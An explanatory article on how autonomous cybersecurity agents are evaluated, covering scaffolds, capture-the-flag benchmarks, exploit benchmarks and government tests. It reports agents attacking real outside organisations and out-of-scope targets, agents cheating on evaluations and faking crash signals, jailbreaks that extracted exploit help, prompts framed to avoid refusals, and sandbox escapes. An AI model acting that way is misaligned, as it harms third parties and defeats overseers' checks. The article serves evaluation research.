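# Testing autonomous cybersecurity agents: how evaluations are built and what they measure

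## What a cyber agent evaluation is

A cyber agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system works on a computer-security task with little or no human direction, while testers record how far it gets. The task may be to break into a practice network, turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or keep an attacker out. The testers want to learn what the system could do on real networks.

Automated hacking is older than the language models that now do most of it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which programs found and exploited flaws on their own. The paper dates the larger change to the years after 2020, when language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) began to look up information, operate tools and act over many steps.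 Tests changed as the models did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began in 2023 by putting questions to chatbots. It then moved on to capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the solver must recover a hidden string, and later to simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI outlines this history in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### The agent under test

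An agent consists of a language model, a scaffold, tools and a budget. The model can only produce text, so it acts through the scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output as new text and manages the model's memory of earlier work. The scaffold also connects the model to its tools, such as a command shell, a debugger or a network scanner. The budget caps the time, money or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that one attempt may use. In Cybench, an early benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, the scaffold kept the original instructions and the last three exchanges in memory, and it stopped the agent after 15 rounds.

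A test result reflects the model and its scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can make an enormous difference. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test in which researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks under two scaffolds. With the best earlier scaffold, the model captured a critical asset in 3 of the networks. With Incalmo, the researchers' own scaffold, it did so in 37. Incalmo lets the model choose among a few high-level actions, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and leaves the exact commands to specialised helper agents. When the researchers removed that layer, success fell to zero.

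These results call for some caution, because the same team built both the networks and the winning scaffold, and capturing one asset counted as a success. Still, anyone who had stopped at 3 of 40 would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for this kind of attack, when the low score was due to the scaffold.

### Flaws, exploits and the course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner does not permit. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. For example, a program might crash whenever someone opens a certain malformed picture. The crash shows that a flaw exists, but the attacker still needs a picture that makes the program carry out the attacker's instructions, and many crashes never lead to a working exploit.

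A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once the flaw is public and a fix is out, it is called a one-day (or N-day). Attackers can then study the fix and target the many systems that have not installed it. Testers often imitate a zero-day by giving the agent an old, vulnerable version of a program without mentioning the flaw. The imitation is imperfect because the model may recall the flaw from its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example of such recall. Astra, the company's flagship model, failed to exploit the browser-engine flaw that the testers had described to it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control.

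An intrusion into an organisation takes more than one exploit. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, looking for machines, services and people to target, and then gains initial access to one machine. From there the attacker moves to other machines and gains the privileges of more powerful users, such as administrators. The attacker often repeats both steps several times before reaching the goal, which might be to steal data or disable a system. In the 2017 breach of Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, attackers exploited a web-server vulnerability and then used passwords stored in plain text to reach dozens of databases.

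Many tests cover only part of this course. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising multi-step attacks, commonly place the agent inside the network at the start, so even taking over every machine doesn't show whether the agent could have broken in.

### Four questions a test can ask

A test can measure what an agent can do (capability), what it tends to do unprompted (propensity), whether the protections around it hold (safeguards), or how much it helps a human (uplift). People often confuse these.

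Capability tests aim to measure the most an agent can do, so testers try to remove whatever holds it back, including the filters that developers place around a model to stop misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra, when asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable, completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% and 90%. Judged on skill by the ordinary-access figures alone, Astra would wrongly appear to be the weaker model.

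A safeguard test leaves the model's protections on and tries to get past them. OpenAI tested whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) would let an attacker obtain working exploits on ExploitBench, a set of browser-engine flaws. The company had also used this benchmark to measure capability, but with different protections. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

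Measuring uplift requires human participants. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial commissioned by AISI, 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges, even with AI. Their own follow-up compared agents with humans directly, and they concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills far more widely available, even to people without expertise. Together, the two studies show that an agent's own score is a poor substitute for a trial with people, but they don't isolate the difference between assisting a person and working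 alone, because newer models explain some of the contrast, perhaps most of it.

Testers measure propensity by giving the agent an opportunity to do something nobody asked for and counting how often it does it. Propensity is what people most easily misread from a test designed for something else, as happened with an AISI exercise in July 2026. AISI wanted to measure capability and ran seven models through 122 attempts to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions in its *Incident Report* (2026), 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

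Those runs did not test whether safeguards would have stopped the agents, because AISI had switched the cyber filters off. They also did not measure uplift, because no human was working with the agents. As evidence of propensity, they show that agents can behave this way without anyone prompting them to, but they do not give a usable rate. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, and AISI had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI declined to say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

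AISI later built a test for that tendency, and OpenAI published results from it for Astra. Other language models simulated the network and the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real systems. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This comparison would serve no purpose in a capability test. The results are still uncertain, because Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that influenced its actions.

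### From threat model to report

An evaluation has eight steps: threat model, tasks, environment, agent set-up, repeated runs, scoring, review of trajectories, and report. A made-up task can illustrate all of them.

The threat model sets out who might attack, what they want and what they already have. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software and a major intrusion into the international financial system. For each, the company asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time or cost an attacker needs. In the invented case, a criminal with no security training uses an agent to try to steal a small parcel company's customer list.

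The tester now needs a task with a definite end. The company's website has a page for uploading delivery forms that accepts files it should reject. A settings file on the web server contains the password to a second machine, which holds the customer database. The flag is the "address" of a fictitious customer in that database. The agent receives the website's address, the instruction to recover the flag, and a rule limiting it to these two machines. A hint about the upload page would make this a different, easier task. According to Yan, the usual hints are a description of the flaw, the patch that repairs it, or the record of a crash.

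The tester builds the environment by running both machines as containers (isolated software packages that behave like separate computers) on a private network with no internet access. Then she solves the task herself in the intended way, to catch errors like the faulty prompts of July 2026. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended.

Next, the tester sets up the agent. She records the exact model version and turns off the developer's filters, because the evaluation measures capability. She picks a scaffold, gives the agent a shell and a network scanner, and allows two million tokens per attempt.

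She would learn little from one attempt, because a model's output varies from run to run and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks in 3 of 10 attempts, so a tester who had tried it once would probably have seen a failure. She therefore runs the parcel task ten times, each time on fresh copies of both machines.

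A short program does part of the scoring by comparing the agent's answer in each run with the flag. Four runs match. To measure how far the others got, the tester has also set five milestones: finding the faulty page, running a command on the web server, reading the password, logging in to the database machine, and recovering the flag. Without these milestones, a run that stopped one step short would score zero, the same as a run that never found the page.

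Someone then has to read the trajectories, the full records of what the agent wrote, did and saw. One of the four successful runs never touched the database. The agent found a copy of the flag that the web server's builder had left in a log file. One of the six failures happened because the database machine had not started. The tester deletes the log, fixes the start-up problem and repeats all ten runs, since the shortcut had been open in every run. This time three runs recover the flag, four stop after reading the password, and three find the page and get no further, for an average of 3.0 milestones out of five. On large benchmarks, models do much of this reading. For ExploitGym, a collection of real software flaws, two models audited the transcripts with 94% agreement over 313 tasks, which leaves a fair number of verdicts for a human to settle.

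The report should give the result together with everything it depended on: the model version, the missing filters, the scaffold, the tools, the token limit, the three successes in ten, and why the first batch was discarded. The result doesn't show that the agent would rob a real parcel company, because nobody was watching this network for intruders and the tester had put the flaws there to be found. AISI drew a similarly narrow conclusion about Mythos Preview, that it could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks it already had access to.

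### Who runs the tests, and for what

Developers usually test a model first because they have it before anyone else. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with long trials against a real browser and a real operating system, in which its experts supervised the agent but could not give it ideas. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk rules. Because of that finding, OpenAI needed protections against malicious users, and separate protections against unauthorised actions by the model itself, before release. An internal advisory group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

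Companies that test their own models have an interest in good results, and outside testing only partly solves this problem. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had Astra attempt 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI, the company being evaluated, published these results in its own system card. Universities also develop tests that anyone can inspect, such as Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which both OpenAI and government testers have used.

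AISI is the most prominent of the government testers. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Its methods ranged from automatically graded questions to trials with human participants. AISI also uses its findings to advise defenders. After testing Mythos Preview, it urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

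Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of CAISI's published work focuses on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of an American model released about four months earlier, and separately rated its safeguards as mixed.

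The two institutes also separated skill from safeguards when they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the 32-step network attack, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The US models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, so their scores can be used to compare skill but not protection. The institutes published their results on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and mostly defenders are left to act on the test results.

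## Capture-the-flag tasks and their limits

Testers borrowed the capture-the-flag task from human competitions, in which teams race to find the flags. Many of these contests are sets of separate puzzles in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The puzzles suit AI testing because they already exist and human teams have shown that they can be solved.

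### From contest puzzle to benchmark item

A tester turns a puzzle into a benchmark item by packaging it so that software can run and mark it without human help. Each of Cybench's 40 tasks has a description, starter files and an evaluator that compares the submitted flag with an answer key. The agent works inside a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. If the puzzle involves attacking a website, the site runs on a separate task server that the agent can reach only over the network.

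The prompt has to tell the agent what the puzzle is without giving away the solution. It also has to get past the model's training to refuse hacking requests. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues told each model it was a security expert assessing a system for vulnerabilities. They counted only five refusals, all from Claude 3 Opus.

In one task, from a Hong Kong contest called HKCert, a website asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets the site's source code and network address. One of the files contains the username and password, and the program that checks the codes mistakenly accepts the wrong kind of value. The agent has to find both flaws and use them together to get the flag.

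As in the parcel example, a flag that the agent reached by a shortcut counts the same as one it got by solving the task as intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Marking can also be too strict. Anthropic found that its version of Cybench had rejected some correct answers, and it revised its figures.

Zhang and colleagues give partial credit by splitting each task into subtasks, questions that lead towards the flag. The Hong Kong task has five. An agent running GPT-4o correctly named the file with the leaked password, failed to name the file with the faulty check, and then got the remaining three right, including the flag. The third question mentioned the file the agent had missed, so the mistake did not affect its later answers.

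Zhang and colleagues score such a run in two ways. The subtask score is the share of questions answered correctly, here four out of five. The subtask-guided score counts only the final question, so this run gets full marks. For the unguided score, the agent attempts the task again without the questions and gets credit only if it finds the flag.

### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

Cybench draws 17 of its tasks from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. All four are professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, and the table gives the results for four of them.

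| Model | Whole task, unguided | Whole task, guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Each scoring method puts a different model first, but the differences are small, since one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided lead over GPT-4o amounts to two tasks, and it was the only model for which Zhang and colleagues could not rule out substantial overlap between the solved tasks and the training data. Llama solved six tasks with guidance and three without, which suggests that it could carry out some steps it would not have thought of alone. OpenAI's o1-preview answered nearly half the subtasks but solved only four whole tasks, with or without guidance. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken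 the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

By April 2026 the benchmark was no longer difficult. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved every task it tried on every attempt, a pass@1 (the chance of solving a task in one attempt) of 100%. The figure covers 35 of the 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each, because Anthropic could not run the other five on its infrastructure. Even if the model had failed all five, it would have solved 87.5% of the full set.

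A test can't be used to distinguish between models that all get perfect scores. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, also scored 100% on the 35 tasks. But on AISI's 32-step network attack, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the same problem caused some of the confusion about Mythos Preview, because many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturation and didn't show how much better the version released in April was at developing exploits.

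Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models, and it now gives more weight to tasks involving real software. When it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of no public exploit benchmark difficult enough for the model.

Several other benchmarks resemble Cybench. InterCode-CTF takes its tasks from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and NYU CTF Bench takes its tasks from a student contest that New York University runs. 3CB, the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, matches its tasks to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do. Testers also reuse one another's tasks. CAIBench, a collection of benchmarks, includes 38 of Cybench's tasks, so two published "Cybench" scores may not refer to the same set.

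### AISI's narrow suite

AISI calls its own collection of CTFs its narrow cyber suite. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers, each matched to a level of human experience. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks correspond to one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten.

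The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses a subset of 70, made up of 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks. The advanced tasks include developing exploits for memory flaws, breaking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. AISI built them with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

Only the expert tasks still separate the best models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026, and GPT-5.5 later scored 99% on the practitioner tasks. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

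The Decoder reports that the gap between the top two models falls within the margin of error, but doesn't give the margin. It can be roughly estimated from the four percentages, which all match a whole number of successes out of 105, as AISI would get from 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. If every attempt were independent, each rate would have a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A difference of three successes therefore doesn't show which model is better, although the gap of almost 20 points between these two and the older models is harder to attribute to chance.

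In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, from five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The later comparison gives the same model 68.6%, and the reason is unclear. A change of model version is an unlikely explanation, because the newer version of Mythos Preview mentioned in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* got stronger results on cyber tests. A changed task list, a correction to the marking or a fresh set of attempts could each produce a difference of four or five points. The April figure therefore shouldn't be compared with the later ones. Setting Mythos Preview's 73% against GPT-5.5's 71.4% would put Mythos Preview ahead, but AISI found GPT-5.5 ahead when it compared the two directly.

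### What CTFs do well

CTFs have limits, but they are hard to replace, partly because they are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a single 100-million-token attempt at one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. On the narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved every time, the average cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The lower cost makes it practical to repeat tasks. AISI gets 350 results per model from five attempts at each of 70 tasks, compared with perhaps ten attempts at a range. It treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

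A CTF is also safe to rerun, since the target can be an isolated copy that the tester deletes afterwards. For these reasons, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) chose the format for *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs: A Second Look*, which checks earlier claims that agents hack nearly as well as people. The paper covers 30 web tasks with 14 kinds of flaw, taken from the XBOW collection, whose makers publish no official solutions. Bouchari and colleagues first solved all 30 by hand so that they could see where an agent went wrong.

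With GPT-4.1, their simplest agent solved 9 of the 30 tasks, and with GPT-5 it solved 19. They then added an evaluator, a second model that could reject a poor action before it ran, and a planner that studied the website first. The total stayed at 19, but the agent became more reliable. The number of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 16. The average cost per task fell from 90 cents to 59. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19 tasks using Opus 4.5.

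The four tied scores are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-5 agents had three attempts at each task and needed only one success, while Claude Code had one attempt. Claude Code succeeded in 63% of its attempts and the best GPT-5 agent in 59%. All the agents struggled with the same kinds of task, including those involving flaws in a site's business rules and flaws that depend on precise timing. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that agents remain below human level. That was fair for models from 2025, but they did not test any model as capable as Mythos Preview.

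The study also illustrates that CTFs are most useful when agents still fail some of them. An agent that cannot exploit a small, undefended website with a known flaw is unlikely to do better against a bank. A low score is therefore some evidence of safety, if the tester gave the agent a decent scaffold and budget. But some puzzles are contrived. For example, failing to find a message hidden in invisible characters doesn't show that an agent would fail to use a stolen password.

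Partial credit makes failures more informative. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark of ten tasks in which the agent attacks a complete virtual machine. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used published solutions to divide each task into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining a first foothold. The agent doesn't see these checkpoints, unlike Cybench's questions, which guide the agent as well as grade it. After the attempt, one model summarises the record and another judges which checkpoints the agent reached. The team checked these judgements against human ones before relying on them.

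The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests on the same tasks, no agent had captured the final flag, so ordinary scoring would have given every model zero. The researchers excluded expensive models to keep costs down, so the 35% doesn't measure the best AI available in 2026. Each checkpoint also counts equally, however hard it is, and most of the difficulty may lie in the last one, so an agent that reaches 35% of the checkpoints isn't necessarily 35% of the way to a successful attack. The method works only for tasks with a single route to the flag, because an agent that found an unexpected route could miss checkpoints and still capture the flag.

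### Does a high score show an ability to attack?

High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. Solving a CTF and breaking into a company both involve finding and exploiting a flaw, but skill at the first implies skill at the second only if the ways in which a CTF is easier don't matter much. A CTF always has a solution, and the agent knows what to attack. The target is small, and the task usually tests one skill. Clumsy attempts carry no penalty, and nobody is defending the target.

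Knowing that a solution exists helps more than people might expect. A real system may have no way in, and a sensible attacker will eventually move on. In a CTF, giving up is always the wrong answer, so an agent earns no credit for recognising a hopeless target. According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers saw a hint of the guarantee's effect with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model was very good at escaping sandboxes (closed environments that confine a program) when they contained known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploits in a correctly configured sandbox with current security updates. That is only one failure, and the model clearly doesn't need the guarantee to succeed, because Anthropic also reports that it found zero-days in real software, where nobody had planted anything.

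*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find their own targets. It put 40 vulnerable web services on one virtual machine and did not tell the agents which services were there or what was wrong with them. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags and two wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted eight flags and GPT 5.2 seven, all of them correct. None of the models tested came close to solving half the tasks, but the test did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

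Rani and colleagues argue that ordinary CTF benchmarks don't measure the ability to choose targets and drop unpromising ones. The argument is sound, but their results support it only weakly. In their tests, one agent scans the machine and lists the services, and then the scaffold assigns each service to a separate team of agents with a fixed budget. Each team is therefore given a single target, much as in Cybench. The low scores may be due as much to tight budgets as to poor choices. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same 40 services, first one at a time and then all together, with the same total budget.

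The small scope of a CTF also helps the agent. In the Hong Kong task, the leaked password was among a handful of files, all part of the puzzle. The agent also had the website's source code, which an outside attacker would often lack. A company's network contains huge numbers of files and services that don't help an attacker. Rani and colleagues point out that a benchmark without such distractions gives agents fewer false leads, which can make their reasoning look better than it is.

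It is less clear that CTFs test only one skill at a time. The Hong Kong task requires exploiting two flaws, and Rani and colleagues count 28 of their 40 challenges as involving at least two stages of an attack, though only nine involve three or more. AISI believes that even its expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, not a whole intrusion.

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that performance on isolated tasks is a poor guide to performance in whole operations. Their benchmark combines CTFs with knowledge quizzes, simulated networks, privacy tests and attack-and-defence contests, in which each side attacks the other's services while protecting its own. The models they tested scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests.

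That drop is real, but it is between answering questions and competing against an opponent, so it doesn't show that a model with a high CTF score will fail at longer operations. The right combination of model and scaffold improved attack-and-defence results by a factor of up to 2.6, so part of the shortfall may come from how the agents were set up. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops one of the agent frameworks in this field.

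AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives more direct evidence because it tests the same models on both narrow tasks and a 32-step network attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the network attack it fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only about as far as Opus 4.5 in the network attack. Two models with similar CTF scores can therefore differ a good deal in how far they get through a long attack. AISI cannot tell whether the models that fell behind lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

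CTF scoring also ignores noise, meaning activity that a defender could notice. An agent that finds the flag after hundreds of failed logins gets the same mark as one that logs in on the first try. Bouchari and colleagues found that their simplest agent often worked through one plausible but irrelevant idea after another, and that it took more steps in its failed attempts than the agents with an evaluator or a planner. Successful attempts took only about 11 steps on average. On a monitored network, every extra command could raise an alarm. An agent in a CTF has no reason to be careful and may never try to work quietly, so a high score doesn't show whether it could.

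Standard CTFs have no defender, which matters most for claims about well-protected organisations. Nobody changes a stolen password or disconnects a machine halfway through the attack. Many real systems are almost as neglected, and for those the difference may be slight. An organisation with a security team, however, can change the target while the agent works, and a standard CTF doesn't test whether the agent can cope with that. Attack-and-defence contests do include an opponent, but they also require the agent to protect its own services, so a poor result may come from weak defence or weak attack.

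## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Unlike a CTF puzzle, real software is not guaranteed to contain an exploitable flaw, and it is much larger. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The median task involves 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in a single file.

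Many real flaws cause only crashes, and built-in defences stop attackers from exploiting many of the rest. One such defence moves a program's code and data to random memory addresses each time it starts. Testers often can't tell in advance which flaws an attacker could exploit, so a test may include some that no agent can, making a perfect score impossible. Real programs also contain flaws that the testers don't know about, and an agent may reach the goal through one of those.

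### The ladder of outcomes

An agent locates a flaw when it identifies the faulty code. It triggers the flaw when it produces an input that makes the code misbehave. In this field, "proof of concept" often means such an input. The agent controls the program when it can direct the misbehaviour, for example to read or change parts of memory that it chooses. It reaches the attacker's goal when it uses that control to do something forbidden, such as running its own commands or opening a protected file. The malformed picture in the earlier example only triggered a flaw, since all it did was crash the program.

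This ladder fits memory errors best. On a website that doesn't check permissions, a single request can both trigger the flaw and reach the goal.

A grader can check whether an agent has located a flaw by comparing its report with a list of known flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) provides such a list, with 95 published flaws from eight projects, including missing permission checks and others that don't necessarily cause a crash. The security company AISLE credits its own AI systems with finding all 95, so the list probably has too few of the kinds that AI systems tend to miss. An agent can score well on any list by reporting every suspicious line, unless the grader penalises false alarms. It also gets no credit for a real flaw that isn't on the list.

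To check whether an agent has triggered a flaw, testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory. Sanitizers miss other kinds of flaws. Lee and Brumley (2026) found in *ExploitBench* that flaws in a browser engine's compiler, which translates web code into machine instructions, rarely caused a crash. Those flaws make the compiler produce wrong instructions, which sanitizers don't detect. Agents can also fake a crash. In an early prototype of ExploitBench, a submission could do this by quitting with the exit code that a crash would produce, and Lee and Brumley had to block this method.

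Their grader requires an exploit to demonstrate control, not just claim it. It places a random number in memory for the exploit to retrieve, then rearranges the memory and repeats the test twice. The exploit must succeed all three times to earn credit. Lee and Brumley later found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none had earned credit. An exploit that works two times out of three also gets no credit, although a real attacker could often just try again.

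Evaluations usually use a flag to check whether the agent reached the attacker's goal, but as in a CTF, the flag doesn't show how the agent got in. A goal check can also be too narrow. ExploitBench rejects exploits that finish by launching a program already on the machine, even though many real attackers would do this.

### CyberGym and the patched version

CyberGym tests whether an agent can trigger a known flaw. Its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones break them. Wang and colleagues traced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The agent gets the code from just before that change, a description of the flaw (typically 24 words long), and a working copy of the program to try inputs on.

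In one run, the description named a faulty function for reading images. An agent using GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, found a sample image among the project's test files and altered a copy. The first change had no effect, but after the agent altered the copy again, the sanitizer reported an error.

The grader runs the agent's input on the program's versions from before and after the fix. The input succeeds if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. Any flaw could crash the old version, but if the patched version doesn't crash on the same input, the fix has presumably removed the cause.

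That inference can produce both false passes and false failures. A fix that makes the program reject malformed files earlier may also block a neighbouring flaw, so an input that triggers the neighbouring flaw would pass. If the fix was incomplete, a correct input may still crash the patched version and be marked as a failure. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes and replaced the patched versions in those tasks with later ones that fully repaired the flaw.

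Testers can adjust the task's difficulty by changing what the agent receives. At level 0, the agent gets no description of the flaw, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws. Level 1, the standard setting, adds the description, and GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9%. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the fix itself, which puts the agent in the position of an attacker studying a newly released patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 flaws to test the whole sequence of finding a flaw, triggering it and writing the patch.

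The best result in the original tests was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. Press reports since then give much higher scores. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version of GPT-5.5, and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberMaterial gives the same score for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the two reports differ on whether a third score, 81.8%, belongs to GPT-5.5 or to a preview of the security version.

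Some of the rise may come from models recalling flaws in their training data. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no statistically significant difference. But the later groups contained at most 142 flaws, too few to establish whether GPT-4.1's drop from 9.7% to 5.6% was real or due to chance. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison on a model whose training data runs past that date.

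### CVE-Bench: any of eight goals

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can attack websites. It uses 40 critical flaws in web applications from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). The agent either gets the catalogue's description of the flaw (the one-day setting) or has to find a flaw by itself (the zero-day setting). In both settings, it succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as taking the site offline, reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. A program on the target server checks whether the agent has achieved any of them.

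Zhu and colleagues confirmed that every task has a solution by exploiting all 40 flaws themselves, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. In the one-day setting, the best agents of early 2025 solved 13% of the tasks when given five attempts at each.

The meaning of a CVE-Bench score has changed between versions, so a score without a version number is hard to interpret. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 corrected problems with the benchmark's validity, and version 2.1.0 stopped accepting an uploaded file as a success and required the agent to run code on the server instead. OpenAI has stopped using CVE-Bench in its own evaluations because the benchmark is saturated.

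### ExploitGym: the flag and the right flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), built by a team that includes several of CyberGym's creators, starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, and the agent has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system.

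The agent must first capture a flag that only unauthorised code can reach. A second AI agent then reads the trajectory and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. With two hours per task and the main defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which the judge accepted 157. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which the judge accepted 120.

The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on all 58 runs they had labelled. A judge using Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw in two of those runs. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs, so its total of 157 may be a little high. At the error rate in that small sample, the total would be about five too high, and Mythos Preview would still lead.

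The missing defences make a much bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with standard protections switched on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. ExploitGym's headline scores therefore measure attacks on weakened software, though 45 working exploits against protected software is still concerning.

Failures are harder to interpret, because some tasks have no known working exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, partly because Opus 4.7 often concluded that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped early. Some of those conclusions may have been correct.

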